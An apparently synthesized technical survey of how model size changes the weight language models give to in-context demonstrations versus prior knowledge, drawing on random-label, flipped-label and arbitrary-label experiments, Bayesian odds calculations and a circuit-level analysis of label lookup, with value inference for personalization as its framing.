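# How model size changes the weight a language model gives to examples over prior knowledge when it infers a person's values

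## Inferring values from examples: evidence in the prompt and prior knowledge

Value inference means predicting how a person will judge or choose in a new case from a few of their earlier choices. Assistants built on language models face this task whenever they act for a user without asking first. Suppose an assistant has a record of two choices. The user refused to let an online shop store their card details, although this means typing them in at every purchase. Later, the user picked a map application that keeps no journey history over one that remembers favourite destinations. A restaurant's booking form now asks for a phone number so that staff can text when the table is ready, and the assistant has to predict whether the user would give it.

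Most people would share their phone number with a restaurant, but this user's past decisions suggest that they would not. Flemings, Fawaz and colleagues (2025) study almost exactly this situation, including the restaurant and the phone number, in *Personalizing Agent Privacy Decisions via Logical Entailment*. They gave models such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 either general norms about sharing data or the particular user's past decisions. The past decisions led to clearly better predictions of what that user would find appropriate, although the models still used them unreliably. This report examines how much weight a model gives to such a record relative to what it already assumes about people, and whether that weight changes as models get larger.

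### Demonstrations, model size and post-training

A model stores what it has learned in its parameters, also called weights, which are numbers that training adjusts. Model size is the number of parameters. Many developers of commercial models do not publish this number, so outsiders can only infer it.

The usual way to give a model a person's record is to put it in the prompt. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), which introduced GPT-3, used the term in-context learning for performing a task from examples in the prompt without changing the model's weights. Each example, called a demonstration, consists of an input and a label. In sorting film reviews, the input is the review and the label is "positive" or "negative". In value inference, the input is a pair of options and the label is the option the person picked. The prompt ends with a new input, and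 the model supplies the missing label. Brown and colleagues typically used 10 to 100 demonstrations and compared the results with a "zero-shot" condition in which the model saw only an instruction.

In-context evidence is the information that the demonstrations provide about the right answer. The labels are only part of it. According to the Stanford AI Lab blog's account of in-context learning, the inputs, the format and the set of possible labels also help a model identify the task. On that account, the demonstrations mostly help the model find something it learned in training and need not teach it anything new.

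A base model has only learned to predict text. Developers usually then turn it into an assistant through post-training, one form of which is instruction tuning, where the model learns to follow written requests. Two models with the same number of parameters can therefore behave quite differently, so comparisons across sizes are hard to interpret unless the models had roughly the same post-training.

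### Values, preferences and surface features

Schwartz (2022), in *Understanding values*, describes values as desirable goals that motivate action across situations. People rank their values, and most decisions involve a trade-off between several of them. Privacy is not among the ten broad values on Schwartz's list, but it fits the description because somebody who cares about it will care whether they are shopping, using a map or at a restaurant. An assistant needs to know how the user ranks privacy against convenience, because nearly everyone likes both. The two recorded choices are informative because each made the user give up some of one for the other.

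A preference is narrower than a value. *AI and My Values* (Yun, Su and Wang, 2026) separates values, which a person deems important, from preferences, which a person selects over something else. Choosing the map application without a history is a preference. It may express a value, or the person may just like the colour of the icon. *Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) uses a distinction from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt to define a deep value as something people want to want when they reflect on it, and a shallow preference as something they simply want.

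A surface feature is a property of an option that is not itself a value, such as formal or informal wording. Surface features can make values harder to infer because they can appear alongside a value in every recorded choice.

### Bayes' rule and the weight on the evidence

Bayes' rule states how far evidence should move an opinion, and it is easiest to work with in odds. Take two hypotheses about the user: that they put privacy first, and that they put convenience first. The prior odds express what the assistant should think before it sees any choices. The likelihood ratio of a choice is how many times likelier that choice is if the first hypothesis is true than if the second is. Then:

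posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio of choice 1 × likelihood ratio of choice 2

Suppose one user in five puts privacy first, so the prior odds are 1:4. Suppose too that privacy-first users take the more private option three times in four, and convenience-first users one time in four. Each of the two recorded choices then has a likelihood ratio of 3, which raises the odds to 1/4 × 3 × 3 = 9/4. The probability that this user puts privacy first is now about 69%, so the assistant should predict that the user will withhold the number.

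With no choices on record, the odds would have stayed at 1:4. *Agentic-Priors*, a 2026 paper on this "cold start" problem, likewise derives everything known about a new user's preferences from the prior. The paper also states an assumption that the multiplication above needs, that the choices are independent once the user's preferences are fixed. If the user made both choices in the week after reading about a data leak, the two together shift the odds by less than a factor of nine.

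Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into a sum. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, apply this form to language models, with the demonstrations as the evidence: the log posterior odds equal the log prior odds plus the log likelihood ratio. A real model may give the evidence more or less than its due, and a weight b captures this:

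log posterior odds = log prior odds + b × (sum of the log likelihood ratios)

At b = 1 this is Bayes' rule. In natural logarithms, the privacy case gives −1.39 + 2.20 = 0.81, or odds of 9:4 as before. At b = 0.5 the evidence counts for half as much, so the sum is −1.39 + 1.10 = −0.29, or odds of 3:4. Convenience is now the more likely hypothesis, so the prediction reverses, although the user and the record have not changed.

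| Private choices on record | Odds for privacy, b = 1 | Odds for privacy, b = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1:4 (20%) | 1:4 (20%) |
| 1 | 3:4 (43%) | 1.7:4 (30%) |
| 2 | 9:4 (69%) | 3:4 (43%) |
| 3 | 27:4 (87%) | 5.2:4 (57%) |

With two recorded choices, the switch happens at a b of about 0.63. A model with the lower weight needs a third choice to switch.

One model relies more on the evidence than another if it has a larger b, but that does not necessarily make it more accurate. At b = 2, the same two choices, of a shop and a map, would give odds of 81:4, which is far too high for so little evidence.

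Some researchers put the weight on the prior instead. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, gave models an answer from an outside source, such as a calculator's wrong result for a sum, and measured how much weight the models still gave their own earlier leaning. On arithmetic, they found weights between 0.20 and 0.65, whereas Bayes' rule uses a weight of 1. In the privacy case, a prior weight of 0.4 with the evidence at full strength would give odds of about 5:1 for privacy, so a low weight on the prior shifts the odds in the same direction as a high b. The two weights affect which of two hypotheses is more probable only through their ratio. However, these numbers do not carry over to value inference, because a supplied answer to a sum is a different kind of evidence from a user's choices.

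Behavioural experiments can estimate the prior by asking the model without demonstrations, but they can measure only the combined effect of the strength of the demonstrations' evidence and its weight, b. For example, a model for which each choice is nine times more likely under privacy, with b = 0.5, makes the same predictions as one for which each choice is three times more likely, with b = 1. The formula describes a model's outputs and does not imply that the network computes odds internally.

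### Two kinds of prior

So far "prior" has meant the prior over answers, which is what the model would answer without demonstrations. It can come from the meanings of words or from what people usually prefer. *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* (van Steenkiste and Linzen, 2026) gives a simple example. A model that recommends flights often assumes that everyone wants the cheapest one. A traveller who twice pays extra for a direct flight gives evidence against that assumption, and a large enough b will overcome the assumption.

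The prior over rules is a separate prior about which kind of rule to assume when several fit the demonstrations equally well. Ashkinaze and colleagues, whose benchmark tests models on conflicts of this kind, describe a patient who keeps choosing doctors that take time to explain the treatment options, even when the wait is longer. By coincidence, all of these doctors specialise in family medicine. Every recorded choice therefore fits both the rule that the patient wants a doctor who explains and the rule that the patient wants a family doctor.

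In the formula, each choice is as likely under one rule as under the other, so each likelihood ratio is 1 and its logarithm is 0, which stays 0 when multiplied by any value of b. Even ten more choices of the same sort would leave the odds between the two rules where the prior over rules put them, so a model can follow its demonstrations perfectly and still recommend the wrong doctor. Only a choice that separates the two properties can help, such as one between a surgeon who explains everything and a family doctor who is always in a hurry.

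It is less clear what sets the prior over rules, but simplicity may play a part. *Belief or Circuitry?* (2026) models in-context learning with a prior that penalises complex hypotheses, so a complex rule needs more evidence before it is preferred. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) makes a similar assumption about training, giving more complex ways of predicting a lower prior probability. If this carries over to people's choices, the value a language model infers depends heavily on which rules are simple for it. The phrase "family medicine" appears in the text of each option, while the model has to work out respect for a patient's autonomy from several details. A simplicity prior would therefore favour the surface feature, though neither paper tests such a case.

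### Why size could matter in either direction

Larger models may benefit more from the same demonstrations. Brown and colleagues trained eight models, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters. On a task that required removing stray symbols from a word, the larger models improved much faster as the number of examples grew. But larger models also have more prior knowledge. Across 42 benchmarks, accuracy without demonstrations rose steadily with model size, and accuracy with demonstrations rose faster. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, the largest model scored 64.3% with no demonstrations and 71.2% with many, so most of its score came from prior knowledge.

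Stronger prior knowledge and a better reading of the examples both help a model when the prior favors the right answer. When a person is unusual, they push the prediction in opposite directions, and the arithmetic alone doesn't determine which has the larger effect. Suppose a larger model has learned more about how people behave and starts with odds of 1:16 that a person values privacy over convenience. If it finds each of the person's two choices three times more likely under privacy, as the smaller model did, the odds become 9:16 and it predicts convenience. If it also recognizes more clearly that cards and maps involve the same trade-off, and finds each choice five times more likely under privacy, the odds become 25:16 and it predicts privacy.

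Direct measurements do not settle how model size changes the weight a model gives to examples over prior knowledge. Liu, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *The Direction of Ignorance*, studied a very basic prior, the overall frequency of each word in the training text, and found that larger models generally rely on it less once they have plenty of context. Kawada and Kellis found that the number of parameters did not account for the weight their models gave to prior leanings; that weight varied with the combination of model and subject. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, showed nine models a record of 64 coin tosses, then showed them further tosses to measure how many new tosses the models treated the record as being worth. The correct value is 64. The models' values ranged from 20 to 53 when they read the tosses one by one and from 9 to 151 when they read a summary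 of the counts, and a model with 397 billion parameters came no closer to 64 than models with 8 billion. The three studies measured different quantities, and none of those quantities involves a person's choices.

Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, study a task closer to inferring a person's values. A simulated traveller chooses among three flights in each of five rounds, and the model has to predict the traveller's choices in new sets of flights. Random guessing gives 33% accuracy. An assistant that applies Bayes' rule exactly reaches 58% after one round and 81% after five.

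| Model | Parameters | After one round | After five rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | 9 billion | 37% | 37% |
| Gemma 2 | 27 billion | 37% | 40% |
| Llama 3 | 8 billion | 36% | 38% |
| Llama 3 | 70 billion | 45% | 58% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 7 billion | 37% | 37% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 32 billion | 42% | 49% |

In each family the larger model gained more from the extra rounds, which fits the idea that size helps a model use a person's choices. Even so, the best of the six models did only as well after the final round as the exact calculation does after one. Training can also have a larger effect than size. In *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) tested the 9-billion-parameter Gemma on the same task. Before any special training, it agreed with the exact calculation at about the rate expected by chance. After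 training on that calculation's recommendations, the same-sized model agreed 84% of the time. The task is also limited to preferences over four listed features of flights, which are much simpler than a value that has to be recognised across shops, maps and restaurants.

Experiments on text classification suggest a clearer trend, with larger models following the demonstrations more closely, even when the labels are reversed. But on the one benchmark that sets values against surface features, larger models did slightly worse than smaller ones. This leaves open whether following examples more closely explains how value inference changes with model size, and whether it matters for personalization, where an assistant has only a few of a person's choices and that person may differ from most people.

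## Experiments with reversed and meaningless labels

The simplest way to test whether a language model uses the labels in its demonstrations is to change them. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) replaced each demonstration's correct label with a random one, so a glowing film review was as likely to be labelled "negative" as "positive". The models' scores fell by only 0 to 5 percentage points.

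### Random labels

Min and colleagues used 26 datasets, covering tasks such as sentiment analysis, hate speech detection and question answering, and put 16 demonstrations in each prompt. Their six models ranged from 774 million to 175 billion parameters, but they tested the two largest on only six datasets. On average, random labels lowered scores by 2.6 points on classification and 1.7 on multiple-choice questions. Some models did nearly as well when every label was wrong. GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters, kept 97% of the improvement that correct demonstrations gave it on multiple-choice questions, though its performance on classification dropped by nearly 10%.

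Other parts of the demonstrations mattered more. When Min and colleagues used random English words as labels, scores fell by 5 to 16 points for models that predicted the label directly. Replacing the inputs with sentences from an unrelated text collection lowered scores by 3 to 16 points in most set-ups. They concluded, in line with the Stanford AI Lab blog's account, that demonstrations mainly help a model identify a task it already knows from training. An assistant that worked this way would identify from a user's record that its task was to predict choices, then predict what most people choose.

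Yoo and colleagues (2022), in *Ground-Truth Labels Matter*, replied that the averages obscured large differences between tasks. On one hate-speech dataset, GPT-J's accuracy was as much as 80 points higher with correct labels than with entirely wrong ones. They varied the share of correct labels on 17 classification datasets and fitted a straight line to the results. Accuracy fell by about 0.31 points for each percentage point fewer correct labels. On a task with two labels, random labels are right about half the time, so this line implies a loss of about 15 points, several times what Min and colleagues measured. The two groups had scored and prompted the models differently. Yoo and colleagues used accuracy and asked for the label directly. Min and colleagues also used a method that compares how probable the text is under each label, which turned out to be less sensitive to wrong labels.

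The slope of the line ranged from slightly below zero to 0.815 on the hate-speech dataset. It was close to zero mostly on tasks that the models could barely do even with correct labels, so wrong labels could not lower accuracy much. Label imbalance partly explains the high values. If one label is much more common than the other, wrong labels also change how often each one appears in the prompt, which can itself shift a model's answers. The slope fell when Yoo and colleagues balanced the labels on such datasets, but it still averaged 0.308 for GPT-J.

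They also checked whether larger models depend less on the labels because they already know more. Across five models, from 1.5 billion to 175 billion parameters, wrong labels reduced accuracy more as model size increased, up to about 6 billion parameters. Beyond that size, sensitivity to wrong labels levelled off, although accuracy with correct labels kept rising.

### Flipped labels

Random labels remove evidence without consistently contradicting the model's prior. Flipped labels swap "positive" and "negative" in every demonstration, so the demonstrations all contradict the prior and support the same reversed rule. Arbitrary labels such as "foo" and "bar" remove the prior, because neither word has anything to do with film reviews.

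The table shows the expected scores of two hypothetical models on a task with two labels. Both can tell a favourable review from an unfavourable one 80% of the time, but one uses only its prior and the other uses only the demonstrations. Even when the labels in the demonstrations are flipped, the scoring uses the original, correct answers.

| Labels on the demonstrations | Accuracy using only the prior | Accuracy using only the demonstrations |
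|---|---|---|
| Correct | 80% | 80% |
| Random | 80% | about 50% |
| Flipped | 80% | 20% |
| Arbitrary | about 50% | 80% |

Flipped labels separate the two models best, and correct labels cannot separate them. With flipped labels, a model that ignored the demonstrations would still score 80%, and a model that guessed would score about 50%. To score well below 50%, a model has to tell the reviews apart and consistently give the reversed answer, which it can only have learned from the demonstrations.

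Wei, Lu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently*, built their experiments on this reasoning. They chose seven tasks:

- judging the sentiment of film reviews
- judging the sentiment of financial news
- telling subjective sentences from objective ones
- sorting questions by type
- spotting duplicate questions
- deciding whether one sentence follows from another
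- detecting hate speech

The flipping test excluded the question-sorting task because it has six labels. Each prompt contained 16 demonstrations per label, or 32 in total for a two-label task, and each model was tested on 100 items per dataset.

The models came from five families. GPT-3, InstructGPT (trained further to follow instructions) and Codex (trained on computer code) were OpenAI's. The other two were Google's PaLM, with 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters, and Flan-PaLM, the instruction-tuned versions of those three models.

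Wei and colleagues flipped a growing share of the labels, from none to all. The accuracy of small models stayed fairly flat and often did not drop below chance even when every label was wrong, while the accuracy of large models fell far below chance. The InstructGPT model text-davinci-002 scored 90.3% with correct labels and 22.5% with all of them flipped, so it gave the reversed answer on 77.5% of the items. If it had reversed every answer, it would have scored 9.7%. Its prior may still have had some effect, or the extra step of reversing an answer may have caused more mistakes.

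The GPT-3 models' accuracy fell to chance but not below it, which is harder to interpret. The prior and the demonstrations may have influenced the answers about equally, or the answers may no longer have depended on the text at all.

It is unclear how much of this is due to size. OpenAI did not publish the sizes of the InstructGPT and Codex models, so Wei and colleagues assumed that the order of the names in each family matches the order of size. Newer models in a family may also have had different training data. Even the GPT-3 sizes are outsiders' estimates. The largest GPT-3 model, at about 175 billion parameters, should count as large by most standards, but Wei and colleagues grouped it with the "small" models because it behaved like them. This makes the claim that only large models follow flipped labels partly circular.

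The three PaLM models give the cleanest comparison because they had the same training data and procedure and differ only in size. When every label was flipped, the lowest accuracy among them was 31%. However, three models are a small sample, and the paper does not establish why size would have this effect.

The small number of test items is less of a problem for the main result. With 100 items, chance alone can move an accuracy near 50% by about 10 points either way, so small differences on a single dataset mean little. The average over six datasets covers 600 items, which reduces the margin to about 4 points, and a score of 22.5% is much further than that from 50%.

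### Arbitrary labels and instruction tuning

When "foo" and "bar" replaced ordinary labels such as "positive" and "negative", small models lost much more accuracy than large ones, evidently because the small models had been relying on what those words mean. Large models could work out from the demonstrations which label went with which kind of text, and they gained more from each additional demonstration.

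The difference was most striking on two of the harder tasks. On RTE, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, PaLM performed at chance with 8 and 62 billion parameters and well above chance with 540 billion. On ETHOS, a hate-speech dataset, it improved sharply between 8 and 62 billion. Two Codex models performed at chance on both datasets, while a third, code-davinci-002, scored above 80% on both. On easier tasks, such as classifying film reviews, even small models beat chance with few demonstrations. The size at which a model starts to learn from arbitrary labels therefore depends on the task.

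Wei and colleagues also tried a task with almost no language. Each input was a list of 16 whole numbers, and the model had to use the demonstrations to work out which side of an unstated dividing line a new list fell on. The largest Codex model beat chance by 19 points, and the smaller ones by at most 9.

Almost every model did better with arbitrary labels than with flipped ones. The formula with the weight b shows why. Suppose a model starts with odds of 1000:1 that "positive" has its usual meaning, and each flipped demonstration is three times likelier if the meanings are reversed. At b = 1, the model favours the reversed meaning after seven demonstrations. At b = 0.5 it needs 13, and with b below about 0.2 it still favours the usual meaning after all 32. With "foo" and "bar" the odds start at 1:1, so one demonstration is enough to favour the correct meaning at any positive weight. Success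 with arbitrary labels therefore shows that a model can use the evidence, but testing whether that evidence can outweigh a strong prior requires flipped labels.

Instruction tuning made models better at learning arbitrary labels but worse at following flipped ones. With arbitrary labels, Flan-PaLM did better than PaLM, especially at the smallest size, where it gained 9.6 points and nearly matched the 62-billion-parameter PaLM. With every label flipped, PaLM's accuracy fell as low as 31%, but no Flan-PaLM model's accuracy fell clearly below chance. Wei and colleagues concluded that instruction tuning improves learning from examples but increases reliance on prior knowledge even more. This is plausible, because instruction tuning uses many tasks whose labels have their ordinary meanings.

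This may not be a general rule, though. The 22.5% is attributed to text-davinci-002, an InstructGPT model, and InstructGPT models also learned to follow instructions. But in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, a summary for Google Research's blog, Wei and Zhou (2023) attribute the same drop to code-davinci-002, a Codex model. If the blog is right, there may be no exception. The comparison between PaLM and Flan-PaLM is more reliable because Wei and colleagues knew that both started from the same models. They did not compare GPT-3 with InstructGPT because they could not tell whether instruction tuning was the only difference.

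### Recognising a task and learning a mapping

Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, offered a way to reconcile these results with those of Min and colleagues by separating two abilities. Task recognition means identifying the task from the demonstrations and then answering from prior knowledge. Task learning means picking up a new mapping from inputs to labels.

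They measured recognition alone by using random labels, which carry no reliable mapping to learn. They measured learning alone by replacing the labels with numbers, letters or symbols and removing the task description from the prompt. They drew a new assignment of symbols to labels for every test item, because the models can have priors even about numbers (the models tended to associate "0" with "negative"). They ran these tests on 16 classification datasets with GPT-3, LLaMA and OPT models, the smallest with 350 million parameters.

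Recognition hardly changed with model size or the number of demonstrations. Even the smallest GPT-3 model beat random guessing by about 10 points with eight randomly labelled demonstrations. Learning increased with both model size and the number of demonstrations. Small models did about equally badly with any number of demonstrations, while large models kept improving as they saw more. With 32 demonstrations, the largest models did better with abstract labels than with random ones, so a consistent mapping to meaningless symbols helped them more than familiar words assigned at random.

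This helps explain why Min and colleagues found in 2022 that replacing correct labels with random ones barely reduced performance. Most of their experiments used 16 demonstrations and models of at most 13 billion parameters, and in that range performance comes mostly from recognizing the task. Pan and colleagues found a wider performance gap between correct and random labels in larger models with more demonstrations.

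Both studies tested the largest GPT-3 model. When Wei and colleagues flipped the labels, its accuracy did not fall below chance. In the tests by Pan and colleagues, it needed only 16 demonstrations with numbers as labels to match its accuracy with ordinary labels. So it could learn a new mapping when it had no prior against that mapping. Learning also improved more steeply with size on sentiment tasks than on the harder tasks of judging whether one sentence follows from another.

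Pan and colleagues use the word "learning" cautiously, because a model that handles abstract labels well may be matching the pattern to something it already knows from training. They note that this could count as an advanced form of recognition. The distinction matters for value inference because predicting an unusual user's choices requires the model at least to connect particular options with particular answers, and task recognition does not supply that connection.

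### How far demonstrations overcome the prior

Wei and colleagues judged success by whether accuracy fell below 50%. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (Kossen, Gal and Rainforth, 2023) set a stricter standard, testing whether a model given enough flipped demonstrations becomes as certain of the reversed labels as it would be of the ordinary ones. The researchers tested LLaMA, LLaMA-2 and Falcon models on nine tasks, with every number of demonstrations from zero to the most that fit in the prompt, and recorded the probabilities the models gave to each label as well as their final answers.

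The probabilities showed effects that accuracy can miss. Random labels usually made predictions worse, and more so in larger models. On a dataset of news topics, for example, they lowered the average log probability of the right answer by 0.31 in Falcon with 7 billion parameters and by 0.90 in Falcon with 40 billion. Kossen and colleagues also made up a task that no model could have seen in training. They used private messages written by two of the paper's authors, and the models had to tell who wrote each one. Nearly all the models beat chance, and larger LLaMA-2 models did better than smaller ones.

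On flipped labels, the models scored above chance against the reversed answers. But their certainty plateaued below the level they reached with ordinary labels, and the curves suggested that more demonstrations were unlikely to close the gap. Telling the models in the prompt that the labels were flipped helped at first, then stopped making a difference. Kossen and colleagues concluded that demonstrations cannot fully overcome a preference learned in training. They disputed both earlier claims, that large models override their priors and that small models do not change their predictions.

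The disagreement is partly about what counts as overriding. A model can give the reversed answer most of the time but with less confidence, as text-davinci-002 appears to do, scoring 77.5% on reversed answers and 90.3% on ordinary ones. The claim about small models is harder to defend. Some of the models that Kossen and colleagues tested have only 7 billion parameters, while the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 had performed at chance. The tasks and the number of demonstrations differed, but the contrast suggests that a model's training matters as well as its size.

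Nor did the remaining gap in certainty consistently shrink as models grew. Kossen and colleagues measured it as a difference in entropy, which is higher the more evenly a model spreads its probability over the labels. The figures for LLaMA-2 are:

| Task | 7 billion parameters | 13 billion | 70 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.17 |
| Financial news | 0.40 | 0.47 | 0.40 |
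| Hate speech | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.26 |
| News topics | 0.75 | 0.95 | 1.00 |

A larger gap means the model was less certain with flipped labels than with ordinary ones. As model size increased, the gap shrank on film reviews, grew on hate speech and news topics, and ended where it began on financial news. Larger models may be more certain with ordinary labels, which would widen the gap without any change in how they handle flipped ones.

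The plateau is also a problem for the formula with a fixed b. If every flipped demonstration added the same amount to the log odds, the model would eventually become as certain as it is with ordinary labels. A plateau implies that later demonstrations add less and less. The order of the demonstrations also matters. When Kossen and colleagues switched from ordinary to flipped labels halfway through a prompt, or the other way round, the models favoured whichever rule came last, although they had seen equally many examples of each. A single b is therefore a rough average over a user's record, and the order of the user's choices in the prompt could change the prediction.

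The experiments described so far date from 2022 and 2023, and their models are now several generations old. *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (Bornschein, Lyle and colleagues, December 2025) tested flipped labels on Navigate, a task in which the model reads a series of steps and says whether they lead back to the starting point. In the flipped version, it has to answer "No" when they do and "Yes" when they do not. Gemma 2 with 27 billion parameters still struggled severely when it had only demonstrations to learn from.

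Fine-tuning, which changes the model's weights, worked much better on the same examples. It worked best when the training prompts contained demonstrations. Adding a warning that all answers were flipped improved the fine-tuned models further. So the examples contained enough information to learn the reversed rule, but the models had difficulty using them when they appeared only in the prompt.

Bornschein and colleagues ran this test on only one model size, so it cannot show a trend with size. Navigate is also harder than judging a film review, because the model must solve a small puzzle before reversing the answer. If it often gets the puzzle wrong, the labels will seem less consistently reversed, which weakens the evidence against its prior.

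### Images that contradict expectations

The size trend has reappeared in current models that take images as well as text. In *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (October 2026), Wang, Wu and colleagues used pictures that conflict with what a model has learned to expect. When shown a peacock with three legs and asked how many legs are visible, models often answer "two". The demonstrations were pictures of other animals, such as a dog with five legs, each paired with the correct count.

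Besides counting legs, the models had to name the colour of an animal, the shape of a traffic sign, the direction an object faced and the position of one object relative to another. Of the 1,160 main test images, 510 contradicted the usual answer and 650 agreed with it. Demonstrations included each possible answer about equally often, so a model could not improve just by learning which answers were common.

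In the Qwen3-VL family, 16 demonstrations raised accuracy on the contradictory images by 27.2 points for the 235-billion-parameter model and 15.1 points for the 32-billion-parameter model. Accuracy on the ordinary images changed little (+2.9 and −1.6 points). If the models had learned only the answer format from the demonstrations, accuracy should have risen on both kinds of image. Models with 4 and 8 billion parameters gained less, and their gains were less concentrated on the contradictory images.

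The larger models' accuracy across the study's three settings was still improving between 16 and 32 demonstrations. Two of those settings used simple drawn figures without a misleading expectation. The gains for contradictory images were measured separately, by comparing 16 demonstrations with none.

Wang and colleagues also repeated the random-label test. On the simple figures, the largest model's accuracy fell from 81.1% without demonstrations to 57.5% with 32 demonstrations whose labels were shuffled. The smallest model, with 2 billion parameters, went from 63.7% to 63.4%. So within one model family, the smallest model behaved as Min and colleagues had described, while the largest depended heavily on the labels.

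The trend was uneven across tasks and model families. On the direction task, demonstrations lowered the 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy on contradictory images by 11.5 points and raised the largest model's by 39.8 points. On the counting task, the 32-billion-parameter model gained slightly more than the 235-billion-parameter model. The 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 improved with four demonstrations, then got worse as the number rose to 16, possibly because so many images make the prompt very long.

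These models were all instruction-tuned, so Flan-PaLM's failure on flipped labels does not mean that such models always stick to their priors. To follow flipped labels, a model has to call a good review "negative", which is wrong by any ordinary standard, whereas Wang and colleagues' demonstrations had correct answers and showed the model that it should go by the picture rather than by what is usual. An unusual user's record resembles the pictures in this respect, because somebody who withholds a phone number from a restaurant is departing from what most people do, not changing what any word means. The model can see the peacock's legs in the picture, but it has to infer the user's answer in a new case from their earlier choices.

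Demonstrations also helped much less when the models could not read the evidence reliably. Wang and colleagues asked models to count between 8 and 16 plain shapes, a task that involves no misleading expectation. The effect of demonstrations varied by number, and for some numbers, including 10 and 15, the models were less accurate with demonstrations than without.

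## Why larger models follow the examples more

*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) gives the most detailed explanation so far of the size trend that Wei and colleagues found. Gao and Gao traced the steps inside the network when models sort short sentences into two classes with arbitrary labels, such as "foo" and "bar". They first studied three base models of 3 to 4 billion parameters (Qwen3-4B, SmolLM3-3B and Llama-3.2-3B), then compared four sizes of Qwen3, from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters.

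### How a model looks up a label

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and passes a list of numbers for each token through a stack of layers. Attention heads are the parts of a layer that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. A head computes a query for the current token, and a key and a value for each token up to and including it. The better a token's key matches the query, the more of that token's value the head copies.

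Gao and Gao measured each answer by its margin, the natural logarithm of the ratio of the right label's probability to the wrong label's, in nats. At a margin of 0, the two labels are equally likely, and at 2 nats the right one is about seven times as likely as the wrong one.

First, about twenty attention heads in the middle layers copy the class of each demonstration sentence to the label that follows it. The position of the label "foo" then holds both the label itself and the fact that the sentence before it was, say, a complaint. The label serves as the value and the class as the key. To test this, Gao and Gao made pairs of prompts that differed in one respect and moved parts of the network's internal state from one to the other. When they swapped "foo" and "bar" throughout a prompt, the values at the label positions carried 86% of the effect in Qwen3-4B. When they replaced one demonstration's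 sentence with a sentence of the other class, the margin fell by 2.87 nats, mostly through the keys. A different sentence of the same class and length changed the margin by only 0.08 nats, so the effect depends on the class rather than the particular sentence.

The model does the lookup when it reaches the new sentence. About ninety heads in the upper layers, which Gao and Gao call readers, compare the new sentence's class with the stored classes and copy the labels that match. Disabling twenty readers lowered the margin by 0.74 nats, while disabling twenty random heads from the same layers barely changed it. Each head directly contributes at most 0.2 nats, so a confident answer requires many of them.

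A gate controls whether the lookup takes place. The weights that a head gives to all the tokens must add up to one, so a head with nothing to look up still has to attend to something, and the readers fall back on the first token of the prompt. Gao and Gao describe the share of a reader's attention that goes to the matching labels as:

share = n × e^L / (n × e^L + other labels + remaining text + e^S)

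Here n is the number of matching labels, L is how well they match and S is how strongly the head favours the first token. With two matching labels, two other labels, a value of 5 for the remaining text and L = 2, the matching labels get only 19% of the attention when S = 4, but 60% when S = 1. The gate works mainly by lowering S relative to L.

Sixteen heads in the early layers detect when a label has appeared more than once, and the gate then opens. The model retrieved the right label about 20% of the time with one demonstration per class, 60 to 80% with two, and 96% with six. Gao and Gao also trained a very small model from scratch and found that it developed a gate only if its training included prompts where no label repeated and looking one up gave the wrong answer. So a gate is useful because most text containing an arrow is not a list of demonstrations.

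The formula fitted nearly all the readers at twelve demonstrations but failed at eighteen, where it predicted too much attention to the matching labels. In one reader, those labels received 18% of the attention when there were six of them and 19% when there were nine. Adding demonstrations mostly spread a fixed amount of attention over more of them. This may help explain why Kossen and colleagues found that, past a certain point, more flipped demonstrations did not make models more certain, although Gao and Gao did not test that connection.

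Finally, some heads, which Gao and Gao call brakes, work against the answer. With arbitrary labels, about two dozen brakes in Qwen3-4B lower the score of the most recent label, which offsets the readers' tendency to attend more to later demonstrations. Disabling them raised the average margin by 1.39 nats, nearly tripling it, but the model then favoured whichever label came last. When the labels are real words, brakes also lower the score of the answer that the word's meaning suggests.

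### Demonstrations against word meaning

Gao and Gao then used labels with meanings. The models had to tell animals from food, English from Spanish, questions from statements, or good experiences from bad ones, with twelve demonstrations in each prompt. Each prompt had a natural version, which labelled sentences about animals "animal", and a flipped version, which labelled them "food". In both versions, the correct answer was the one that matched the demonstrations. A positive margin on flipped labels therefore means the model favoured the reversed label, which Wei and colleagues would have recorded as accuracy below 50%.

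The two versions make it possible to split the margin into R, the part that follows the demonstrations, and P, the part that follows what the words mean. With natural labels the two parts point the same way, and with flipped labels they conflict:

natural margin = R + P

flipped margin = R − P

R is therefore half the sum of the two margins, and P is half the difference. The results for the Qwen3 base models, in nats, were:

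| Parameters | R | P | Natural labels | Flipped labels | P ÷ R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 1.07 | 1.10 | 2.18 | −0.03 | 1.03 |
| 1.7 billion | 1.72 | 1.58 | 3.30 | +0.14 | 0.92 |
| 4 billion | 2.87 | 2.52 | 5.40 | +0.35 | 0.88 |
| 8 billion | 3.90 | 2.85 | 6.74 | +1.05 | 0.73 |

In the smallest model, the demonstrations and the word meanings cancel out, so the two labels are about equally likely. A margin of 1.05 makes the reversed label nearly three times as likely as the ordinary one (74% to 26%). The larger models followed flipped labels because R grew by a factor of 3.6, faster than P. P still more than doubled, so these models did not rely less on word meaning.

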